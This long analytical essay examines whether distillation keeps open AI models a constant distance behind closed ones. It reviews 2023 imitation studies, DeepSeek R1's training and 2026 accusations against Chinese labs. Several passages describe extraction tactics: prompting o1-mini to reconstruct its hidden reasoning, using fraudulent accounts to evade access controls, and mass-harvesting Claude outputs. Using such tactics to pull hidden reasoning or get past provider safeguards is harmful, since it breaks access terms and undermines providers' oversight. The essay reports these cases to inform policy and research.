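# Whether distillation keeps open AI models a fixed distance behind closed ones

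## What distillation is, and the claim about open models

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets through training. Some companies publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Such models are called open-weight models, or open models for short, and include DeepSeek's R1 and many of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other companies keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API) that takes in a prompt and sends back text. Models of this kind, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are called closed models.

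For several years, the most capable publicly available models, known as the frontier, have been closed, and open models have reached the same level some months later. A common explanation is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In this view, developers train open models on the outputs of closed ones, so open models can follow the frontier at a roughly fixed distance but cannot pass it.

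### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages. In the first and largest, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of general text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal but tends to continue a question rather than answer it. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens those that earn a reward, for instance because a program can check that the answer to a sum is right. RL led to models that write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024.

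Developers imitate another company's model mostly during fine-tuning. This stage requires example answers, and a stronger model can write millions of them.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

The word comes from a narrower technique. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to move what a large, slow network had learned into a small one that was cheap to run. The large network is the teacher and the small one the student. They noticed that a teacher's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot, and such ratios reveal how the network generalises. A language model produces the same kind of information at every step, since it assigns a probability to every word in its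 vocabulary. (Strictly the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words.)

The method works as follows. For each possible next word w the teacher computes a score v(w), and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(v(w)/T) / Σ exp(v(u)/T), with the sum running over all words u

T is the temperature. It is 1 in ordinary use, and a higher value flattens the distribution, so that very small probabilities grow large enough to influence training. The student has its own scores and, at the same temperature, its own probabilities q(w). Training then pushes down this quantity, the loss:

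matching loss = −T² · Σ p(w) · log q(w), with the sum running over all words w

The loss is lowest when the student's probability equals the teacher's for every word. Developers usually add a second term that rewards the student for the true answer, and the factor T² keeps the first term from losing influence relative to the second as the temperature rises. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

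Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a small one trained in the normal way made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted one number to correct its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. This technique can be called probability-matching distillation.

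What most people now mean by distillation is simpler: the teacher writes text and the student trains to predict it. If y(1), y(2) and so on are the words of the teacher's answer, the loss is

text loss = −Σ log q(y(t) | prompt, y(1), …, y(t−1)), with the sum running over all positions t

This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. The only difference is that a machine wrote the example answers, so it is reasonable for *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, to treat the method as a way of producing extra data.

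Kim and Rush (2016) compared the two methods for translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They reasoned that a student should ideally match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to sum over. Instead, they trained the student on one translation of each sentence, the best they could find by searching the teacher's likely outputs. For German into English, that translation held on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability. Even so, students trained this way did better than students that matched word probabilities for English into German, and about as well for Thai into English. A student can therefore learn as well or better from output that contains less information about the teacher's probabilities. However, Kim and Rush owned their teacher and could run it over a training set of four million sentences, unlike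 a customer who pays by the word.

### What an API customer does not see

Suppose a prompt ends "Take the tablet with", and the teacher gives "water" 60 per cent, "food" 30 per cent and "milk" 10 per cent. Under probability matching at temperature 1 the student receives all three numbers, and its loss is

−0.6 log q(water) − 0.3 log q(food) − 0.1 log q(milk)

which is lowest at exactly 60, 30 and 10. (At temperature 2 the targets would be about 47, 33 and 19, which brings out the less likely words.) An API customer who sends the same prompt gets back one word. Six times in ten it is "water", and the loss is then −log q(water), which keeps falling until the student gives "water" 100 per cent. One time in ten the word is "milk", and the same formula pushes the student just as hard towards milk. The customer does not learn that food was half as likely as water, or that the teacher was in any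 doubt.

Repeating the query improves the estimate of the teacher's probabilities, but slowly. About a third of the time, ten queries would not produce "milk" at all. Estimating the 60 per cent for one word of one answer, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,400 queries. In a large dataset the noise partly cancels, because similar contexts recur and because the text loss, averaged over the teacher's possible words, equals the matching loss at temperature 1. Sampled text therefore gives the same signal with more noise.

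Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects about them, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that probability matching is not possible through a closed model's API, because the API does not return the information that matching requires. He prefers to call today's practice "synthetic data".

A hidden reasoning trace is probably the more serious loss. If a model writes a thousand words of working and the API returns only the final answer, a student can learn to produce that answer from the question, but repeated queries won't recover the missing steps. With the trace, the student can learn to predict each step as well. OpenAI's o1-mini showed customers only a summary of its working. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, describes one group that prompted o1-mini to expand the summary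 into full steps, though the expanded version may not match the original working. Google at first let users read the traces of its Gemini models and then hid them, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists prompts that draw out reasoning among the patterns the company now tries to detect.

### Who may distil what

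A company that distils its own model avoids these difficulties because it already has the probabilities and the traces. Anthropic says frontier developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives OpenAI's "mini" models as an example in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

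Contracts restrict distillation by outsiders. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users own the output they receive but may not use it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Services Agreement* applies the same ban to business customers, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also give customers ownership of outputs and forbid them to use the service to train competing models without Anthropic's approval.

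These are private contracts, and distillation itself is not illegal, as Reuters noted in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and open-model developers used to worry about the clauses too, but that the worry died down in 2024 and no provider took action against the smaller developers. The current dispute concerns scale and deception. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, accepts distillation as a standard technique but objects to developers using false accounts or evading access controls to distill a competitor's model.

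### Three claims in one

The explanation for the gap between open and closed models bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is dependence, meaning that open models improve mainly because their makers imitate closed ones. This is a causal claim, so proof that a developer used closed models' outputs would not settle it, because the outputs might have added little. A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.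 That concession deserves some weight, since such evidence would strengthen the article's case.

Another claim is that the teacher's ability is a ceiling for the student. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) says that distilled models are "naturally bounded by the capabilities of their teacher model", and that developers who rely on them fall into a cycle of dependency. The losses above give this some support, because a perfect copy of the teacher minimises the matching loss. But the argument applies only to a student trained solely on the teacher's unfiltered output. If a developer removes the teacher's wrong answers before training, or adds reinforcement learning afterwards, the loss no longer implies a limit.

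Lambert offers Claude Sonnet as a counterexample. Sonnet, the middle model in Anthropic's range, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to distillation from Opus. The case is suggestive, but Lambert is an outsider and the details of the training are unpublished. Claims of this sort also depend on identifying the teacher correctly. The student that Huang and colleagues distilled from OpenAI's o1-mini solved 13 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. That was more than o1-preview, which solved 12, but fewer than its teacher, which solved 21.

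Finally, the claim is that the lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open model reaching it, stays about the same. A constant lag doesn't mean a constant difference in test scores. If the frontier starts to climb twice as fast, the same lag in months corresponds to twice as many points. Epoch AI describes the record of open models as a "constant-ish lag", while SCSP's chart of American and Chinese models, which measures the gap in points, shows it shrinking and then growing again between 2023 and 2025.

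Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A developer might need a teacher's text to get started, then surpass the teacher with reinforcement learning. A student that never surpasses its teacher might trail by two months or two years, depending on how fast its developer can gather answers and train on them, and on what the closed companies choose to release. And if the ratio of computing power between two groups of laboratories stayed steady, the distance between them could too, even if neither copied the other. In its essay, Epoch AI leans towards this last explanation, treating computing power as the main factor and distillation as a way to narrow the disadvantage but not remove it.

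### Why the answer matters

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic disputes that good Chinese models are evidence that these restrictions have failed. It argues that the Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for controls. Reuters suggested that distillation could undercut the controls by letting developers build on their rivals' work. Both arguments depend on Chinese models owing much of their progress to distillation. If imitation contributes little, Chinese progress is a more direct test of what the controls achieve.

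Closed companies also have money at stake. How much they can earn from an expensive advance depends heavily on how long they remain the only seller, which the lag roughly measures. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities of "exploiting American expertise and innovation" (Michigan Public, 2026). He wrote that distilled copies can seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, a security-industry association. He also granted that the copies do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

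For safety, the ceiling and constancy claims matter more than the dependence claim. A provider can monitor a closed model and withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. If open models could only follow closed ones, and always by about the same number of months, each dangerous capability would appear first behind an API, and governments would have those months to prepare even without a rule delaying open releases. If either claim is false, the gap could disappear.

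## What the imitation models of 2023 did and did not copy

The first widely discussed evidence of what distillation from a closed model can do dates from 2023, when university groups fine-tuned open models on OpenAI's answers and other researchers checked what the models had learned. The results still shape the debate, although the student models were small, the teacher models are long outdated, and models did not yet write long reasoning traces. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites them to show that a student can closely imitate its teacher's style and remain less competent.

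### Alpaca and Vicuna

Early in 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford group turned the version with 7 billion parameters into an assistant. The group used 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for more. This gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The result surprised the group, who warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca often made up facts, more so than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania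 as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

Vicuna followed at the end of March, from a team based at Berkeley and four other institutions. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. GPT-4 wrote the 80 test questions and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. The team announced "90%* ChatGPT Quality" and, in a note linked to the asterisk, described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

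That percentage is easy to overinterpret, because even a very poor assistant would have looked respectable on this scale. Plain LLaMA, which had no training as an assistant, scored 513 points in its own comparison with Vicuna, about three quarters of ChatGPT's total. The compute used to make Vicuna is also easy to understate. Its fine-tuning took about 200 processor-hours (eight processors for a day), on top of the 135,000 that Meta had spent training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

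### The Berkeley experiments

By May 2023 many people in the technology industry believed that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building imitation models, which are open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to resemble it. Their base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. To imitate ChatGPT across all kinds of request, they gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

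About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated around 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

On benchmarks, by contrast, broad imitation left accuracy about where it had been in the base model, or lowered it, on all four tests. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; Natural Questions, which asks for facts; and HumanEval, which asks for short programs. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

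The most informative part of the study varied the imitation data and the base model separately. As the researchers added data, crowd workers' ratings soon levelled off and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. With larger base models, both ratings and scores rose steadily. The researchers' explanation was that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a small set of answers could not make up the difference. Even 150 million tokens of imitation data is very little compared with the roughly one trillion tokens in LLaMA's first training stage.

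Imitating one narrow task worked much better. For factual questions, the group took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more in the same form. For summarising, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages and tested the student on news articles. The results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA were:

| Model | Natural Questions, % correct | News summaries, word-overlap score |
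|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no imitation | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA, broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA, narrow imitation | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Narrow imitation closed about two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT on factual questions and half of it on summaries. Some of the difference on factual questions may come from format. Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the reference, which penalises a model that has learned to chat, and the narrow training data had the same short form as the test. The 6,000 generated pairs are also unlikely to have contained most of the facts in the test, so the training probably helped the student bring out knowledge it already had, which is how the researchers think fine-tuning works.

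### Why the raters were misled

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the students matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time, and the student trained on the most imitation data did so 81 per cent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 per cent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 per cent for LLaMA to 98 per cent for the student, the same as for ChatGPT. The students also learned to decline questionable requests, as ChatGPT does, and their output became less toxic.

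In one example, the student and ChatGPT answer a technical question about two machine-learning algorithms. The student's answer has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content is completely wrong. A rater who does not know the subject can judge little except the layout. The researchers had also removed programming prompts from the human test because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the raters never saw answers from one of the areas where imitation had failed.

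It makes sense that style transfers first, because a habit such as opening with an overview recurs in thousands of training examples, while any particular fact appears once or not at all. When the teacher's answers contain facts the student has not learned, training the student to reproduce them may also do harm by teaching it to guess confidently. Gudibande and colleagues raise this possibility, which would help explain the weak factual accuracy, but they did not test it separately.

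Using a model as the judge did not solve the problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by Vicuna's makers, examined this method. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. But it accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 even when it had a reference solution. Sorting the questions by subject showed where Vicuna was weak. It won 47.5 per cent of its comparisons with other models in the humanities, close to GPT-3.5's 53.8 per cent, but only 18 per cent in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 won 63.8 per cent.

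Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx later isolated the effect in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The chat version solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5 per cent, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the chat version's answer 84.4 per cent of the time. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more.

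### Whether the base model is the real advantage

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain most by building better base models, and that a company with a strong base model has an advantage that imitation can't easily remove. Evidence since then supports the importance of the base model, but not the stronger reading, common in later retellings, that imitation transfers only style.

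In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters on twelve datasets. Using much the same ShareGPT conversations as the Berkeley group, they got gains where that group had found none. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0 in school mathematics and from 28.6 to 34.1 in programming. The 65-billion-parameter model gained about nine points on each but still trailed ChatGPT, by 59 to 76 in mathematics and 56 to 88 in programming. Wang and colleagues replied directly to the Berkeley paper, arguing that imitation data can bring significant improvements if it covers a wide enough range of skills.

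Zheng and colleagues also found gains in knowledge. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 3,000 selected conversations raised its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3, although GPT-4 already rated its answers about as highly as those of the full Vicuna. With the full dataset of 370 million tokens, the MMLU score reached 47.1. Zheng and colleagues had an interest in Vicuna looking good, but MMLU is multiple choice, so an appealing style can do little to raise the score. It is not clear why the Berkeley curves stayed flat. Part of the reason may be that the full Vicuna dataset was more than twice the size of the largest one at Berkeley.

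The Berkeley study was also narrow. Its largest student model had 13 billion parameters, and its training data was ordinary chat answers. Such answers averaged 358 tokens in Wang and colleagues' copy of ShareGPT. An answer of that length often gives a conclusion with little of the reasoning behind it.

Microsoft researchers based their June 2023 reply on this. In *Orca*, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on answers that included explanations. They took tasks from a large public collection and added instructions, such as to think step by step and justify the answer. They collected about 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, and trained the model on ChatGPT's responses before GPT-4's. The Berkeley group had written that matching ChatGPT broadly would require enormous datasets that were also much better and more varied.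 The Microsoft team answered that such datasets were attainable.

On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7, against 23.3 for Vicuna and 48.9 for ChatGPT. On questions from exams such as the SAT and the American law school admission test, it scored 41.7, against 29.3 for Vicuna and 47.2 for ChatGPT. These results suggest that a student of this size can learn more than style. But GPT-4 scored much higher, at 67.4 and 62.0, and Orca did worse than ChatGPT on some tasks that depend on knowledge of the world, such as sport. The tests were mostly multiple choice, and many of Orca's training tasks were closer to exam questions than Vicuna's chats were, so Orca may be nearer to narrow imitation of very many tasks than to broad imitation. Orca also had dozens of times as many examples as the Berkeley models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the explanations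 themselves contributed.

### What this implies for dependence and the ceiling

Wang and colleagues compared training with and without closed models' outputs, which helps test the claim that open models depend on closed ones. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA once on a mixture of human-made datasets and once on the same mixture plus three datasets containing GPT outputs. Adding the GPT outputs barely changed the mathematics score, which rose from 38.5 to 40.5, but it raised the programming score from 25.0 to 35.9 and the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model from 35.0 to 56.5 per cent. Across the five tests that did not rely on GPT-4's preference, the average gain was about 3 points. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with its successor, LLaMA 2, while keeping the training data the same, raised that average by more, about 7 points. In 2023,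 at least, open models therefore depended on closed ones for much of the style of their answers and for a smaller part of their ability.

The 2023 work is weaker evidence that a student model cannot surpass its teacher than its reputation suggests. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that imitation models are "roughly upper-bounded" by their target, but they listed this as a limitation and did not test it. Their students stayed below ChatGPT on the benchmarks, apparently because of limits in their own base models. Since the students never reached ChatGPT's level, the experiment cannot show whether they could have surpassed it. Orca scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on one benchmark, but it had also learned from GPT-4 and remained well below it.

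A student's level also does not simply follow its teacher's. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which the student's size and training data stayed fixed while the teacher improved. Better teachers helped at first, but beyond some point they made the student worse, and a longer training run changed which teacher was best. The student's capacity can therefore limit its performance well before the teacher's ability does.

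Imitating reasoning traces later gave different results. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes how small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat GPT-4 on mathematics benchmarks, though they often copied the form of long reasoning without its logic.

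## What DeepSeek and others are accused of, and what reinforcement learning adds

Small models could learn from R1's reasoning traces because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the model's weights in January 2025 and let users read the traces. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1, previewed four months earlier, solved 79.2 per cent. OpenAI soon suggested that DeepSeek had caught up partly by distillation.

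### OpenAI's accusation and DeepSeek's reply

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it published none. According to Interconnects, the accusation was that DeepSeek had extracted the reasoning traces that o1 hid from users. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. If so, DeepSeek had the opportunity to distill OpenAI's models, but the amount of data taken does not show which models, if any, DeepSeek trained on it.

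OpenAI raised the subject again in February 2026, when it sent the US House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to free-ride on American laboratories' work. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (2026), OpenAI claims that Chinese developers are trying to recreate the whole training pipeline. OpenAI released no logs to support its accusations on either occasion.

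In a written reply to reviewers for the journal Nature, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, which Nature published in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues write that their base model, V3-Base, trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

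Anyone can download R1 and test it, but DeepSeek did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot verify its denial. The training method is better evidence because it shows how much a model can improve without a teacher's traces.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first built a model called R1-Zero. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, using questions whose answers a program can check. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and there is a further reward for laying out the working and the answer in the required format. Training then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

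advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct, ignoring the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

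The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds already. DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on AIME problems, while larger models improved a great deal. Gudibande and colleagues also emphasized the importance of the base model in 2023.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check earlier steps and try other approaches, although this stage of training gave it no examples to copy.

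R1-Zero may still have benefited from other models' output. Guo and colleagues say V3-Base had seen a significant volume of reasoning in its mathematical and programming text, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. Some of that ability could have come from pages written by OpenAI's models. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 existed. After this training, it scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. The model cannot have seen o1's traces, but it could have seen ordinary answers from older GPT models, and its gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

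R1-Zero was awkward to use, since it mixed English and Chinese and wrote working that people found hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with cold-start data, a few thousand example traces that give a model a first grip on the task. By its own account it took these from R1-Zero, kept the ones that were readable and reached the right answer, and had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a more natural style. Further rounds of training followed:

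| Model | Latest training step | AIME 2024, % correct | Following instructions (IF-Eval), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1, first version | Fine-tuning on cold-start data | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, second version | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1, third version | Fine-tuning on a larger, mixed dataset | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 |

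A few thousand traces were enough to raise V3-Base's mathematics score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent. This is relevant to the accusation because a similarly small number of traces from a closed model could have had the same effect. But once DeepSeek had R1-Zero, it could generate its own traces. R1's later stages also reused writing and general question-answering examples from DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, so conclusions about R1-Zero may not apply to all of R1.

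### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher. It fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024, % | Science questions (GPQA Diamond), % | Programming (LiveCodeBench), % |
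|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled from R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled from R1, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled from R1, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled from R1, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Student models clearly learn much more than style from long traces. The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o, though it did worse on science questions, which require more knowledge. Larger students also scored higher, as they had in 2023.

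At 32 billion parameters, a model distilled from R1 scored 25.6 points higher on the AIME than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is cheaper and works better for small models, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. It also doesn't test the two methods together, which the researchers expect would do substantially better than distillation alone.

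The result is good evidence that a smaller model benefits from a teacher, but weaker evidence that open models depend on closed ones, because the teacher was itself an open model. Since January 2025, any developer has been able to collect full reasoning traces without using a closed company's API.

### How developers use a teacher in 2026

Developers now usually combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the sequence in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026). The developer gathers on the order of a million prompts and collects a teacher model's answers to them, ideally with the reasoning included. Fine-tuning the new model on these answers gives it an initial approach to the tasks. The model then writes many answers of its own, and the developer trains it on the good ones. A long stage of reinforcement learning follows.

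The first step explains why some Chinese models have told users that they are Claude. A model that learns to predict Claude's text also learns how Claude describes itself. These claims are evidence that Claude's text was in the training data, but they don't show how much it helped.

Lambert thinks distillation is "becoming less impactful" because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. When most of that performance came from fine-tuning, a million good answers from Claude could take a model close to the frontier. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing power goes to generating the model's own attempts, and another company's model cannot generate them for it.

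Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because closed models can grade the attempts. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap* (2026), reply that a large run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Sending them all to a model such as Claude Fable would be extremely expensive and probably too slow, and it might work no better than using the developer's own grading model.

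This seems right about grading, but a closed model could also contribute a good deal by writing the training tasks, without grading or answering any of them. Anthropic says some of the accused laboratories sought tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, and Lambert says good prompts are often the hardest thing to get.

The best teacher is also not obvious. OpenThoughts, an open project that builds datasets of reasoning traces, found in 2025 that QwQ-32B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on the reasoning tests. Lambert says many people have since tried replacing QwQ-32B's traces with those of much stronger models and failed to improve their students. One possible reason is that the students' earlier training resembles Qwen's too closely. Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, doubts that even unlimited traces from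 Claude would reliably make Olmo smarter. If the best teacher is often an older open model, losing access to the newest closed one may set a developer back less than it appears.

### Whether a student can beat its teacher

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied how a student's performance depends on its teacher's. They used probability matching to train students of many sizes from teachers of many sizes, then measured how well each model predicted new text. Some students with relatively weak teachers predicted it better than the teachers did. The researchers also found that a student learns better from an existing teacher than from ordinary text only up to a certain amount of computing power, which grows with the student's size.

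The study shows that imitation does not strictly limit a student to its teacher's level, even without reinforcement learning. But it tested modest language models on predicting text, which is very different from solving research problems, so it provides little evidence about how often a student would overtake a teacher at the frontier.

DeepSeek's own models offer a closer test, because R1 started from R1-Zero's traces. In mathematics, R1 scored 59.0 per cent after the cold-start stage, against 77.9 for R1-Zero, and 79.8 after reinforcement learning. Its competitive programming rating reached 2029, against R1-Zero's 1444. R1 ended below R1-Zero on the science questions and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Still, reinforcement learning can take a student past the model that supplied its first examples, at least where a program can check the answers.

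If OpenAI is right that o1 was one of R1's teachers, R1 matched its teacher on the 2024 AIME but fell short on the 2025 AIME, where it scored 75 per cent to o1's 80. The 2025 problems appeared after R1 was trained. These results are consistent with a teacher's ability setting a ceiling for its student, but they are equally consistent with two laboratories using similar methods a few months apart.

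### The accusations of 2026

The dispute grew beyond DeepSeek in 2026. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP's report also describes a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic disclosed that campaign in June and said it took place between 22 April and 5 June.

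| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

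Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was behind the February campaigns. It watched MiniMax collect Claude's outputs while MiniMax was still training its own model. When Anthropic released a new Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. This is the best single piece of evidence of a developer following the frontier closely. However, SCSP points out that the counts come from Anthropic and that nobody has independently verified them.

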